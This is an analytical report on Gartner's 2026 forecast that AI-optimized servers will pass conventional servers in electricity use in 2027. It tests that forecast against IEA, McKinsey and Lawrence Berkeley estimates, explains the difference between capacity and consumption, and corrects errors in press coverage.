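# The Shift from Conventional to AI-Optimized Servers in Gartner's 2026 Data Center Power Forecast

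## What Gartner forecast and what the numbers measure

Data centers house computers, called servers, and the equipment that powers and cools them. In June 2026 the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that servers built for artificial intelligence would overtake conventional, general-purpose servers in electricity use in 2027. It expects the world's AI-optimized servers to consume 175 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, up 84% from 2025, while consumption by conventional servers rises only from 193 to 195 TWh. For 2027 it forecasts 258 TWh for AI-optimized servers and 200 TWh for conventional ones.

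### What uses electricity in a data center

A server is a computer that supplies data or services, such as web pages or a chatbot's answers, to other computers over a network. Conventional servers compute on central processing units (CPUs), chips that can handle almost any task. AI-optimized servers normally have CPUs too, but they do most of their work on accelerators, chips that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations.

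The best-known accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images. Some companies also design chips for AI alone, such as Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates that the United States had 16.3 million servers running in 2018, nearly all of them conventional. By 2024 the estimate was 30.9 million, including 4.2 million with accelerators.

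Besides servers, data centers run separate storage devices and the network switches that move data between machines. They also use electricity for cooling and lose some in the building's power equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity used by its computing, storage and network equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Smith and colleagues put the US average at 1.45 in 2024, so for every 100 units of electricity that reached the equipment, another 45 went to cooling and power losses.

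### The June 2026 table

Gartner divides the world's data center electricity into three segments. Each growth rate compares a year with the year before it.

| Segment | 2025 (TWh) | 2026 (TWh) | 2027 (TWh) | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 | 83.6% | 84.2% | 47.8% |
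| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 | 10.5% | 22.6% | 24.6% |
| All data center consumption | 447 | 565 | 702 | 15.5% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

Gartner rounds its figures, so the 2027 segments add up to 701 TWh and some growth rates differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded values. The matching 2026 figures for conventional servers and infrastructure, both 195 TWh, are a coincidence.

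Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. The world's conventional servers alone use about as much as all US data centers did that year, cooling included. Gartner's world total for 2026 would equal roughly 14% of all the electricity the United States consumed in 2024.

Each segment's share is its figure divided by the total for that year, and its contribution to growth is its 2026 figure minus its 2025 figure. Gartner published only one of these derived figures, the 31% share for AI-optimized servers in 2026.

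| Segment | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 | Share in 2027 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 43% | 35% | 28% | 2 TWh |
| AI-optimized servers | 21% | 31% | 37% | 80 TWh |
| Cooling and other infrastructure | 36% | 35% | 35% | 36 TWh |
| All data center consumption | 100% | 100% | 100% | 118 TWh |

AI-optimized servers account for 80 TWh (68%) of the 118 TWh that Gartner expects data centers to add to their electricity use in 2026. Infrastructure accounts for another 31%, and conventional servers for less than 2%. Gartner expects conventional servers to use slightly more electricity every year, with their growth rate rising from 0.9% to 2.4%. Their share shrinks only because total use grows faster.

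Gartner forecasts that electricity consumption by AI-optimized servers will rise by 80 TWh in 2026 and 83 TWh in 2027. Because these increases are nearly equal, the annual growth rate falls from 84% to 48%. AI-optimized servers still overtake conventional ones in the forecast, even though their growth is closer to linear than exponential.

Gartner's growth rates for 2025 can be used to estimate consumption in 2024. If 95 TWh was 83.6% more than the year before, AI-optimized servers used about 52 TWh in 2024 (95 ÷ 1.836). The same calculation gives about 191 TWh for conventional servers. Gartner therefore expects electricity use by AI-optimized servers to grow fivefold between 2024 and 2027, while use by conventional servers rises by about 9 TWh.

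### Terawatt-hours and gigawatts

Gartner also forecasts data center power in gigawatts (GW), and these figures are easy to confuse with its forecasts in terawatt-hours (TWh). Gigawatts measure the rate of electricity use at a given moment, and terawatt-hours measure the total used over a period. Equipment that draws one gigawatt through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Gartner expects worldwide data center "power demand" to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026, and to reach 290 GW by 2030. If data centers drew 132 GW all year, they would consume 132 × 8.76 = 1,156 TWh. Gartner forecasts consumption of 565 TWh for 2026, which is about 49% of that total and equals an average draw of 64.5 GW. The ratio is also 49% for 2025, and at least 47% for 2030, when Gartner expects consumption of "over 1,200TWh".

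Since the gigawatt figure cannot be average use, it is most likely a measure of capacity, meaning what data centers could draw or what their operators have arranged to be able to draw. In the Australian version of its announcement, Gartner (2026) describes the underlying client report as a forecast of "Data Centre Power Capacity and Consumption", which fits that reading. But Gartner does not publicly say which measure of capacity it uses, and there are several. Smith and colleagues distinguish the computing hardware load that a building's designers planned for from the grid connection its operator requests, and both may differ from the building's highest actual demand.

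Data centers use much less power than their grid connections can supply because operators request enough for the servers, cooling and other equipment, then add a margin. They also keep spare power equipment so that a failure or repair does not shut the servers down. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use only around 50% of their connection capacity on average, mainly because of this redundancy and maintenance, although they warn that the figure is poorly documented. They forecast that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, an average draw of 74 GW, which would require 148 GW of connection capacity at 50% use. Gartner's worldwide figures imply almost the same ratio of average use to capacity.

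The servers themselves also usually run below their rated power, which is the most the manufacturer says they can draw. Servers that answer users' requests need enough capacity for the busiest hour, so they are partly idle for much of the rest of the day. When Smith and colleagues assumed that AI servers of this kind work harder, and draw more power while idle, than in their main case, their estimate of US consumption in 2030 rose from 649 to 782 TWh. The number of servers and the capacity requirement stayed the same. A grid planner needs the capacity in gigawatts, but anyone estimating fuel use or an annual electricity bill needs the consumption in terawatt-hours and cannot reliably calculate it from the capacity.

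Gartner's headlines differ slightly because they use different units. The growth figure for 2026 is 26% in the American release, which is the rise in terawatt-hours, and 27% in the Australian release, which is the rise in gigawatts.

### What counts as an AI-optimized server

Gartner does not define its segments in the June announcement. The closest it comes to a public definition is a label in an earlier forecast of AI spending, "AI-optimized Servers (GPU and Non-GPU AI Accelerators)" (Gartner, 2025). In a forecast of chip revenue, Gartner (2024) described accelerators used in servers as chips that "offload data processing from microprocessors". These descriptions suggest that an AI-optimized server is one with accelerators of any make, including those that cloud companies design for themselves.

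Gartner's server forecasts fit this reading. O'Connell, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Forecast Analysis*, contrasted AI-optimized servers with "general-purpose" ones and expected enterprises to buy 5.6 million servers in 2024 for $66 billion, or about $12,000 each. O'Connell (2025), in a later *Forecast Analysis* covering only AI-optimized servers, expected sales of 3.7 million machines for $461 billion in 2029, or roughly $125,000 each. The comparison is rough because the years and buyers differ, but a tenfold price gap would be expected if the AI category consists mainly of machines packed with accelerators.

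The boundaries of the category are less clear. Smith and colleagues count some servers with only two CPUs and no accelerator as AI servers, because buyers order them with far more memory and networking to run AI models. Gartner may or may not include such machines in its AI segment. Its treatment of network equipment is also unclear. In its May forecast of AI spending, Gartner (2026) listed "AI network fabric", the hardware that connects AI servers to one another, separately from the servers. If the electricity forecast follows the same division, this hardware's power use falls under infrastructure.

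The label "AI-optimized" describes a type of server, wherever the exact boundary lies, and gives little indication of what the server is doing. Conventional servers can run smaller AI models, and any AI service also relies on a good deal of ordinary software. The 175 TWh estimate therefore leaves out some of the electricity that AI uses, both for AI work on conventional servers and for cooling the AI-optimized servers.

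### What Gartner has not made public

The full forecast is available only to Gartner's clients. The 2025 figures are presumably estimates too, because the forecast's title dates it to the first quarter of 2026 and nobody meters the world's servers by type. The public table comes without an explanation of the method, a range of uncertainty or a breakdown by country. Gartner also does not say whether it counts cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues exclude.

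The Berkeley model shows one way to build an estimate of this kind. Smith and colleagues start with annual shipments of each type of server. They assume an average lifetime (five years for servers with accelerators) to work out how many are running at any time. Then they multiply that number by the average power each type draws, add the power for storage and networking, and multiply the total by PUE. Gartner's method may be similar or quite different.

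Each of those steps involves a judgment that can change the result substantially. When Smith and colleagues combined all their low assumptions, and then all their high ones, their estimates of US consumption in 2030 ranged from 521 to 843 TWh, around a main estimate of 649. Gartner's figures, printed to the nearest terawatt-hour, don't show a range like that. Its numbers for 2026 and 2027 are probably more reliable than those for 2030, because analysts can see chip orders roughly six months to two years ahead and have much less to go on after that. Its estimate for the base year, 2025, has barely changed, from 448 TWh in November 2025 (Gartner, 2025) to 447 TWh now.

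### Misreadings in the press

Some of the coverage changed what the figures mean. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) describes the 195 TWh of infrastructure electricity in 2026 as "used by cooling systems". Gartner's segment covers cooling and other infrastructure. Since the three segments make up all data center consumption, this one must include the electricity used by everything Gartner does not count as a server.

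Tom's Hardware also describes the gigawatt figure as peak capacity that nobody has yet built or connected, which cannot be right for the 104 GW in 2025. Data centers consumed 447 TWh that year, an average draw of 51 GW. Only the 28 GW increase from 2025 to 2026 could be new.

The same article puts US data center consumption at 204 TWh in 2026, or 36% of the world total, with AI data centers using 68 TWh of that. Neither consumption figure appears in Gartner's announcement. They may come from the client report, but the 204 TWh figure is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley estimates, which put US data centers at 192 TWh in 2024 and 464 TWh in 2028. TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins*, which credits Tom's Hardware, misreports the 36% as AI data centers' share of US data center consumption, although the figures in its own text make that share one third.

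The most consequential error is misstating Gartner's comparison, which is between AI-optimized servers and conventional servers. TechRadar writes that "AI-optimized data centers" will pass conventional data centers in 2027, and Tom's Hardware writes in its headline that AI servers will pass all conventional data center hardware combined. A comparison of whole facilities would also have to divide the 243 TWh that Gartner forecasts for infrastructure in 2027 between AI-optimized and conventional computing, and Gartner has not published that split.

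Whether AI facilities use more electricity than conventional ones in 2027 depends heavily on how the 243 TWh of infrastructure electricity is split between them. If the split is proportional to server electricity, the AI side uses about 395 TWh in total and the conventional side 306 TWh. But the conventional side would still use more if it accounted for more than about 151 TWh, or 62%, of the infrastructure electricity. That is quite possible, because newer AI facilities tend to waste less electricity. Smith and colleagues estimate an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI equipment in 2024, against 1.45 for all US data centers. However, the heavy networking that AI servers need raises the AI side's share. Gartner's public figures support AI servers overtaking conventional servers in 2027, but they are not enough to determine whether whole AI facilities overtake conventional ones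 in the same year.

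## The view that AI servers overtake conventional servers in 2027

Gartner has a strong case for servers alone, excluding the buildings around them. Linglan Wang, the analyst who speaks for the forecast, spent six years as a lead economist at The Economist Group and now specializes in data center power, according to Gartner. When Gartner announced its November 2025 forecast, she granted that conventional servers and infrastructure add to consumption, but said that "the rapid rise of AI-optimized servers is fueling the increase". By June 2026, when discussing Gartner's new forecast, she was saying that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability".

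That second remark supports her case more than it seems to. If operators want more AI servers than they can find power for, a modest drop in demand would shorten the queue before it reduced the number of servers running. The same shortage could also hold installations below Gartner's numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that the forecast already allows for parts shortages, delayed or cancelled projects, and geopolitical disruption, including conflict involving Iran. Gartner's press release doesn't mention these allowances, so outsiders can't tell how large they are. Her colleague Adrian O'Connell was similarly unworried in July 2025, expecting spending on AI-optimized servers to grow 26.9% a year from 2024 through 2029 as the push for AI capacity outweighed tariffs and politics.

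The best argument for a 2027 crossing follows from Gartner's published table, though Gartner has not made it in its announcements. Servers that operators install in 2026 keep running in 2027. Suppose AI-optimized servers used electricity at a rate of 95 TWh a year in mid-2025 and 175 TWh a year in mid-2026, and that the rate rose steadily. By the end of December 2026, it would be about 215 TWh a year. If operators then added no AI servers in 2027 except to replace old ones, AI servers would still use about 215 TWh that year, more than the 200 TWh Gartner expects conventional servers to use.

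So the crossing hardly depends on growth in 2027. It depends on whether Gartner is right about 2026.

### How much error the crossing survives

The table below shows how far Gartner's forecast would have to be off for the two kinds of server to tie in 2027. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as Gartner published it. The figures are calculated from the June 2026 table.

| What goes differently | Gartner's forecast | Result that produces a tie |
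|---|---|---|
| AI-optimized servers use less in 2027 | 258 TWh | 200 TWh (22% less) |
| AI-optimized servers add less between 2025 and 2027 | 163 TWh | 105 TWh (36% less) |
| Conventional servers grow faster from 2025 | 1.8% a year | 15.6% a year |
| Both 2027 figures are wrong, in opposite directions | 258 and 200 TWh | about 225 TWh each (13% off) |
| Gartner counts some conventional servers as AI-optimized | none | 29 TWh |
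| AI-optimized servers arrive late | on time | about eight months late |

Growth could fall more than a third short of the forecast, even though a 22% shortfall in the total sounds modest for something growing by half in a year. By Gartner's estimate, 95 of the 258 TWh was already being used in 2025, so the whole shortfall would come out of the growth after that.

The margin is wider on the conventional side. To prevent the crossing, conventional servers' power use would have to grow 15.6% a year, from 193 TWh in 2025 to 258 TWh in 2027, when Gartner expects only 200 TWh. *The future AI workload*, by the consultancy McKinsey, projects much faster growth than Gartner does, with non-AI demand for data center power rising 11% a year between 2025 and 2030. At that rate, conventional servers would use about 236 TWh in 2027. This would prevent the crossing only if AI servers also used about 8%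 less than Gartner forecasts.

The row on misclassification matters because the boundary of Gartner's AI category is unclear, and any server that changes category lowers one total while raising the other. Moving 29 TWh, or 11% of the AI figure, between the categories would be enough to produce a tie. That is a lot of electricity, but it is half the shortfall a tie would require without misclassification.

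Forecasters of data center power have made larger errors than this. In *More Power To You*, an analysis for the trade publication The Next Platform, Morgan (2026) recalls the projections that Jonathan Koomey, then a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made in the mid-2000s, when data centers seemed to be heading for nearly 4% of the world's electricity use. By Morgan's account, their share ended up below 2%, because the recession slowed purchases and operators adopted virtualization, software that lets one physical server do the work of several. If Gartner's forecast for AI servers were also too high by half, they would not overtake conventional servers in 2027. But the earlier error built up over years, while Gartner is forecasting a year and a half ahead, with much of the equipment already bought.

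More recent forecasts have instead been too low. In June 2025, 451 Research, a research group within S&P Global, forecast that US data centers would need 58 GW from the grid by the end of that year. S&P Global (2026) put the outcome at about 64.4 GW, up 25% in a year, so the forecast was 10% too low after only six months. If Gartner's AI figure for 2027 were wrong by that much in either direction, AI servers would still overtake conventional servers that year.

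### When the lines meet

Annual totals don't show the date when AI-optimized servers start using electricity at a higher rate than conventional servers. Estimating that date requires assuming that both rates change smoothly and that each annual figure equals the rate in the middle of its year.

On July 1, 2026, AI-optimized servers use electricity at a rate of 175 TWh a year and conventional servers at 195, a gap of 20. Over the next twelve months, the AI rate rises by 83 and the conventional rate by 5, so the AI rate gains 78 on the conventional rate. At that pace, the gap closes in 0.26 of a year, or about three months. The two rates are therefore equal in early October 2026, when each kind of server draws an average of about 22 GW worldwide. If both rates grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount, the date is about two weeks later.

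Conventional servers would still use more electricity over calendar year 2026, because they would be ahead for the first nine months. The first twelve-month period in which AI-optimized servers use more would end around April 2027.

By this calculation the crossing has already happened, but October 2026 is the center of a fairly wide range. If AI-optimized servers use 10% less power than Gartner expects in both years, they overtake conventional servers in mid-January 2027. If they use 10% more, they did so in July 2026. The calculation also assumes smooth growth, while actual installations come in bursts, as a new chip ships or a large site gets its grid connection. Nobody will be able to observe the actual date without metering each type of server separately.

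### Other definitions, other dates

Other firms estimate that AI overtakes all other data center work years earlier or later than Gartner does. McKinsey estimates that this had happened by 2025. Of that year's 82.3 GW of data center demand, it attributes 44 GW to AI (23.1 GW for training models and 20.9 GW for inference, which means running them for users) and 38.3 GW to everything else. McKinsey also expects inference alone to pass all non-AI work by 2029. ABI Research, a technology research firm, expects AI to overtake older workloads only between 2030 and 2031, because companies are slow to move to AI.

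Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. McKinsey divides demand by the work that data centers do, so it can count AI that runs on conventional servers. ABI Research chooses to model active data center capacity rather than start from server shipments or spending. Gartner compares the electricity used by two types of server.

Definitions probably don't explain all of the difference. If Gartner's infrastructure electricity for 2025 is divided between the two types of server in proportion to what the servers use, conventional servers and their share of infrastructure draw about 34 GW on average. That is 89% of the 38.3 GW that McKinsey allots to non-AI work, far above the 49% use of capacity that Gartner's worldwide figures imply. Either McKinsey counts a good deal of conventional-server work as AI, or the two firms disagree about how much ordinary computing there is. The gap between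 McKinsey and ABI Research is even wider. McKinsey expects 155.5 GW of AI demand in 2030, while ABI Research expects 94.8 GW of AI-dedicated capacity in 2035.

None of this is direct evidence against Gartner's forecast, because neither firm is forecasting the quantity in Gartner's table. But whether "AI overtakes conventional computing in 2027" is true depends on the measure used.

### The 500 TWh figure from 2024

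Gartner's earlier forecasts can help readers judge whether to trust its current AI numbers, but the first is confusing. In November 2024, Gartner (2024) estimated that "the power required for data centers to run incremental AI-optimized servers" would reach 500 TWh in 2027, or 2.6 times the 2023 level. It now expects 258 TWh for AI-optimized servers in 2027, so it appears to have cut its forecast roughly in half.

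Dividing 500 by 2.6 puts the 2023 level at about 192 TWh. ITPro's *Power supply shortages are a ticking time bomb for data center operators*, which covered the announcement, gives 195 TWh and adds values for two of the years between. Yet the June 2026 table implies that AI-optimized servers used only about 52 TWh in 2024. Their consumption can't have fallen by almost three quarters in a year when companies were buying them as fast as they could. Read literally, the older series would also mean that AI servers had caught up with conventional ones by about 2023, well before 2027.

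| TWh | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 series, "incremental" AI-optimized servers | 335 | 401 | 500 |
| June 2026 table, AI-optimized servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Difference | 240 | 226 | 242 |
| June 2026 table, AI-optimized servers plus all infrastructure | 254 | 370 | 501 |

Cooling does not explain the difference. The older series is still higher in 2025 and 2026 even when all power for cooling and other infrastructure worldwide is attributed to AI-optimized servers, as in the last row. Gartner also did not simply assume in 2024 that servers run at full rated power. That would make the older figures too high by a roughly constant factor, but the factor falls from 3.5 in 2025 to 1.9 in 2027.

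The series may cover whole facilities that house AI servers, including the conventional servers inside them, since Gartner titled the chart accompanying the announcement "Estimated Incremental Power Consumption of AI Data Centers". That would fit a difference that stays near 240 TWh every year. This is a guess, though, and "incremental" remains hard to explain, because 195 TWh in 2023 is too much to be an addition due to AI. The announcement was imprecise elsewhere too. In it, Gartner said that forecasts of data center growth "over the next two years" ran as high as 160%, but its own series rises by only 49% between 2025 and 2027, and takes the four years from 2023 to rise by about 160%.

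Gartner's older and newer series for AI servers differ more than threefold for 2025. Either they measure different things or Gartner made a very large correction to its 2025 figure, and it has not said which in its announcements. The 500 TWh figure is therefore poor evidence that Gartner overestimated AI servers and then halved its forecast. It is equally poor evidence of foresight, even though the two series rise by almost the same amount between 2025 and 2027, 165 TWh in the older and 163 TWh in the newer.

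Gartner deserves criticism for leaving the older number in circulation. Gartner's *Solving AI's Power Problem with Nuclear Energy* (2025), an interview about small reactors, repeated the 500 TWh estimate in April 2025. Seven months later, Gartner published AI-server figures a fraction of that size without mentioning the earlier ones. The 500 TWh estimate, made in 2024, came from a different analyst, Bob Johnson, and a different client report, on power shortages. Combining a starting point from one series with an end point from the other gives a meaningless growth rate. For example, going from 95 TWh in 2025 to 500 TWh in 2027 would require growth of about 130% a year, which Gartner never forecast.

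### The 2030 forecast and its revision

The first forecast relevant to when AI-optimized servers overtake conventional ones dates from November 2025. Wang expected AI-optimized servers' electricity use to rise from 93 TWh in 2025 to 432 TWh in 2030, and total data center use to rise from 448 to 980 TWh. AI-optimized servers would account for 44% of the total in 2030 and 64% of the growth over the period.

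Less than seven months later, Gartner's total for 2030 was "over 1,200TWh", at least 220 TWh (22%) higher than before. A change of definition is unlikely to be the cause this time, because Gartner barely changed its estimates for 2025. Its estimate for AI-optimized servers that year rose only from 93 to 95 TWh. Instead, Gartner forecast faster growth, with the implied rate for all data centers from 2025 to 2030 rising from 17% to about 22% a year.

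AI-optimized servers probably account for most of the extra electricity. The June press release doesn't include an AI figure for 2030, but Tom's Hardware reported that Gartner expects these servers to use close to half of the total by then. Half of 1,200 TWh would be 600 TWh, up from 432 TWh. Even if their share had stayed at 44%, they would use 528 TWh.

Gartner's recent upward revision also accounts for part of the 58 TWh lead that AI-optimized servers have in the June table for 2027. The end points of the November forecast are compatible with more than one crossing date. If AI-optimized servers' electricity use had grown by the same percentage every year, 36%, it would have reached about 172 TWh in 2027, less than the 200 TWh that Gartner now expects from conventional servers, and the annual totals would have crossed in 2028. If it had grown by the same amount every year, about 68 TWh,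 it would have reached 229 TWh in 2027, enough to cross that year but with half the lead in the June table.

In its June announcement, Gartner did not explain the change or mention the 980 TWh figure. Wang commented on surging demand for AI computing but did not say what she had learned since November. 451 Research also raised its forecast of US data center grid demand in 2030, by 56% between June 2025 and April 2026, from 117.1 to 183.2 GW. S&P Global reported that demand in 2025 had already exceeded its earlier forecast. Gartner may have been responding to similar evidence.

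An upward revision supports the 2027 crossing more than a downward one would, but it also shows that the forecast can change quickly. Gartner raised its 2030 total by 22% in just under seven months. AI-optimized servers could fall short of their 2027 forecast by about the same percentage and still overtake conventional servers. Comparing the two figures slightly overstates the critics' case, because 2030 is much further away and forecast errors grow with distance. Still, one revision is too little evidence to show how accurate the series is at any range.

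The estimate of 175 TWh for 2026, which matters most to whether AI servers overtake conventional servers in 2027, dates from June. A newer forecast would help, but the time of year when one would be expected has nearly passed. Gartner published its 2024 figure a week before its November infrastructure conference in London, and its 2025 forecast in the week of that conference. In 2026 the London conference took place on November 16 and 17 and the Tokyo one from December 1 to 3. As of December 5, Gartner does not appear to have issued a new power forecast at either. Its Las Vegas conference runs from December 8 to 10.

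## The view that conventional data centers keep growing and parity comes near 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI-focused data centers to match the electricity use of conventional ones about three years later than Gartner does. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, published in April 2026, the IEA projects that total data center electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. AI-focused data centers, meaning those with large numbers of accelerator-equipped servers, would use about 465 TWh of the 2030 total. Conventional data centers would use the remaining 485 TWh or so, slightly more than AI-focused ones and about as much as all data centers used in 2025.

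The IEA charts the split for 2025 but does not give the values. It projects that AI-focused use will more than triple by 2030, so the 2025 figure must be below 155 TWh. The growth rates in this table follow from those limits.

| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centers | under 155 | about 465 | at least 25% |
| Conventional data centers | over 330 | about 485 | at most 8% |
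| All data centers | 485 | about 950 | 14% |

The calculations below start from 155 TWh for AI data centers and 330 TWh for conventional ones, which slightly overstates AI's share in 2025. If each kind grows at a steady percentage rate, they reach parity around October 2030. If each grows by a fixed number of TWh a year, they reach it early in 2031. The IEA gives no date for parity.

### How the model works

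The IEA builds its estimates up from server shipments, by the same Berkeley method that Smith and colleagues use. It calculates what each running server draws with a simple formula:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilization

Utilization is the share of a server's computing capacity that is in use. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), a modern server draws around 35% of its rated power when idle. Utilization is below 20% in small, inefficient company data centers and can reach 50% at the largest cloud operators. A server that draws 350 watts idle and 1,000 watts at full load would average 480 watts at 20% utilization and 675 watts at 50%, doing two and a half times the work for 41% more electricity. Conventional computing can therefore grow much faster than its electricity use if operators raise utilization.

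The IEA applies a PUE that varies by region and type of data center. The world average falls from 1.38 in 2025 to 1.29 in 2030.

Conventional use grows in this model mostly because the number of machines grows. In its 2025 report the IEA expected the world's stock of servers to increase by more than 60% by 2030, about a third of that because operators keep servers longer. Servers with accelerators stay below 10% of the stock, but they use so much power that their total capacity rises almost fivefold, against 1.8 times for conventional servers. Gartner's forecast is substantially different, with almost no growth in conventional servers' electricity use through 2027. Outsiders can't easily check the difference because Gartner publishes no server counts with its power forecast.

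One weakness of the model is the age of its data. According to the annex to the April 2026 report, the main source for shipments is still a 2024 dataset from the market research firm IDC, with projections to 2028. The IEA checks this dataset against newer data and uses 2026 figures from the research firm Omdia in its accelerator forecast. If the forecast for conventional servers relies mainly on the IDC dataset, it reflects what analysts expected well over a year before Gartner's current forecast.

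### Four cases, and a range that narrowed

The IEA runs the model under four sets of assumptions, with the Base Case as its central projection. Lift-Off assumes faster adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building, while Headwinds assumes slower adoption and more delays. High Efficiency assumes the same AI use as the Base Case, but with software and hardware that need less electricity.

| Case | 2030, April 2025 report (TWh) | 2030, April 2026 report (TWh) | 2035, April 2026 report (TWh) |
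|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | over 1,260 | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | about 945 | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | about 800 | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | about 670 | 833 | 942 |

The Base Case didn't change in a year, but the gap between the highest and lowest cases for 2030 shrank from about 590 to 175 TWh. The IEA lowered the Lift-Off Case because shortages of memory chips and grid connections make very fast growth less likely before 2030. It also made the two lower cases diverge from the Base Case later, because so much investment is already under way.

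Gartner's 2030 total of over 1,200 TWh would have fallen within the April 2025 range, but it is nearly 200 TWh above the top of the current range.

By November 2026, the IEA's newest estimate was close to the top of its April range. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects data center electricity demand of about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) ties the figure to the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have adopted or announced. The figure is about 50 TWh above April's central projection and 8 TWh below Lift-Off, but the comparison is loose because the figure is rounded and the scenario isn't labeled as the Base Case.

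Kitson's account does not separate AI from conventional use. If all of the extra 50 TWh went to AI-focused data centers, they would use 515 TWh in 2030, compared with 485 TWh for the rest. With steady growth, they would overtake the rest in 2030 instead of 2031. The Lift-Off case also gives 2030 if AI accounts for the whole increase. The IEA's published totals would put the crossing near 2027 only if conventional use grew much less than the agency expects.

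The US figures show that counting shipments does not always lead to a forecast of slow growth. Smith and colleagues' main estimate for US data centers in 2030 is 649 TWh and their lowest is 521, while the IEA expects 426. The two sources nearly agree about 2024, at 192 and 183 TWh respectively, so most of the gap comes from their assumptions about later years. Replacing the US part of the IEA's Base Case with Smith and colleagues' main estimate would bring the world total for 2030 to 1,168 TWh, not far below Gartner's.

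### A data center is not a server

The IEA's 465 TWh covers whole facilities, while Gartner's 258 TWh covers only AI-optimized servers. An AI-focused data center also contains conventional servers, and many accelerators are in data centers that mostly run other workloads.

The IEA's "AI-focused data center" is probably an accelerated server plus its share of the overhead, or something close to that. The IEA's text defines AI-focused data centers as facilities, but the legend of the accompanying chart appears to divide consumption by "Server type". The figures also fit this reading. The IEA estimates that accelerated servers used 24% of all server electricity in 2024. If they are also assigned 24% of the remaining data center electricity, their total is about 100 TWh. According to the later report, AI-focused use rose 50% in 2025 to under 155 TWh, which implies just under 103 TWh in 2024.

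The table below converts Gartner's figures in the same way, by splitting infrastructure electricity in proportion to server use. The IEA doesn't publish figures for 2026 and 2027, so the values shown for those years assume steady percentage growth.

| TWh, including overhead | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Gartner | 147 | 267 | 395 | not published |
| AI, IEA | 155 | 193 | 241 | 465 |
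| Conventional, Gartner | 300 | 298 | 306 | not published |
| Conventional, IEA | 330 | 356 | 385 | 485 |

Gartner and the IEA both put AI at about a third of all data center electricity in 2025, but their figures for 2027 differ widely. The IEA's projection for AI is about 373 TWh in 2029, which is still below what Gartner's figures imply for 2027.

Gartner and the IEA give similar totals for 2026, 565 TWh and about 550 TWh, but they disagree about which equipment uses the electricity. Even a perfect measurement of data centers' total electricity use this year would therefore do little to show which of them is right. Their forecasts for 2030 differed in the same way last autumn. Gartner's total of 980 TWh was within 4% of the IEA's Base Case, but Gartner attributed 432 TWh to AI-optimized servers, while the IEA's growth rates imply only about 300 TWh.

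### Where the two forecasts part

That 300 comes from the 2025 report, which is better for comparing servers with servers. The IEA estimated that accelerated servers used 15% of the 415 TWh data centers consumed in 2024, or about 62 TWh. That was also 24% of server electricity, so all servers used about 259 TWh and conventional ones about 197 TWh. Gartner's 2024 figures can be calculated from its published growth rates.

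| 2024 (TWh) | IEA | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 62 | 52 |
| Conventional servers | 197 | 191 |
| Everything else | 156 | 144 |
| Total | 415 | 387 |

The two forecasts have similar starting points, though the IEA's is more favorable to AI. The starting points may not be fully independent, since the IEA lists Gartner publications from 2014 to 2020 among its sources. The forecasts then diverge on growth. The IEA projects that electricity use will grow by 30% a year to 2030 for accelerated servers and by 9% for conventional ones, while Gartner has AI-optimized servers' use growing by 84% in each of 2025 and 2026.

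At the IEA's growth rates, AI servers use 300 TWh in 2030 and conventional servers use 330 TWh. AI servers first lead in 2031, with 391 TWh against 360 TWh, though rounding could easily shift this by a year. The IEA also says that conventional servers account for only around 20% of the growth in data center electricity use to 2030. That share is 106 of 530 TWh, which would put conventional servers at 303 TWh in 2030, about equal to AI servers.

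Pairing each forecast's AI-server figures with the other's conventional-server figures shows which of the two disagreements matters more. This table gives the first calendar year in which AI servers use more electricity than conventional ones, assuming that conventional servers' use in Gartner's forecast keeps growing at 2.4% a year after 2027.

| | With Gartner's conventional servers | With the IEA's conventional servers |
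|---|---|---|
| Gartner's AI servers | 2027 (258 against 200 TWh) | 2027, barely (258 against 255 TWh) |
| IEA's AI servers | 2029 (231 against 210 TWh) | 2031 (391 against 360 TWh) |

If Gartner's forecast used the IEA's growth rate for conventional servers, AI and conventional servers would be nearly tied in power use in 2027, and a small error in either number would delay the point where AI servers overtake conventional ones to 2028. If it used the IEA's growth rate for AI servers instead, that point would move to 2029 even with conventional servers almost flat. The larger disagreement is therefore about the growth of AI servers, but a reader who accepts Gartner on AI and the IEA on everything else still can't be confident that AI servers will overtake conventional ones in 2027.

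### Estimates that give AI more

Some people think both forecasts start too low. When the IEA's first report came out, Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* quoted Alex de Vries, a VU Amsterdam researcher who founded Digiconomist. He considered the 15% share for AI an underestimate and called the report "a bit vague when it comes to AI specifically". His objection applies at least as much to Gartner, whose figures imply about 13% for the same year.

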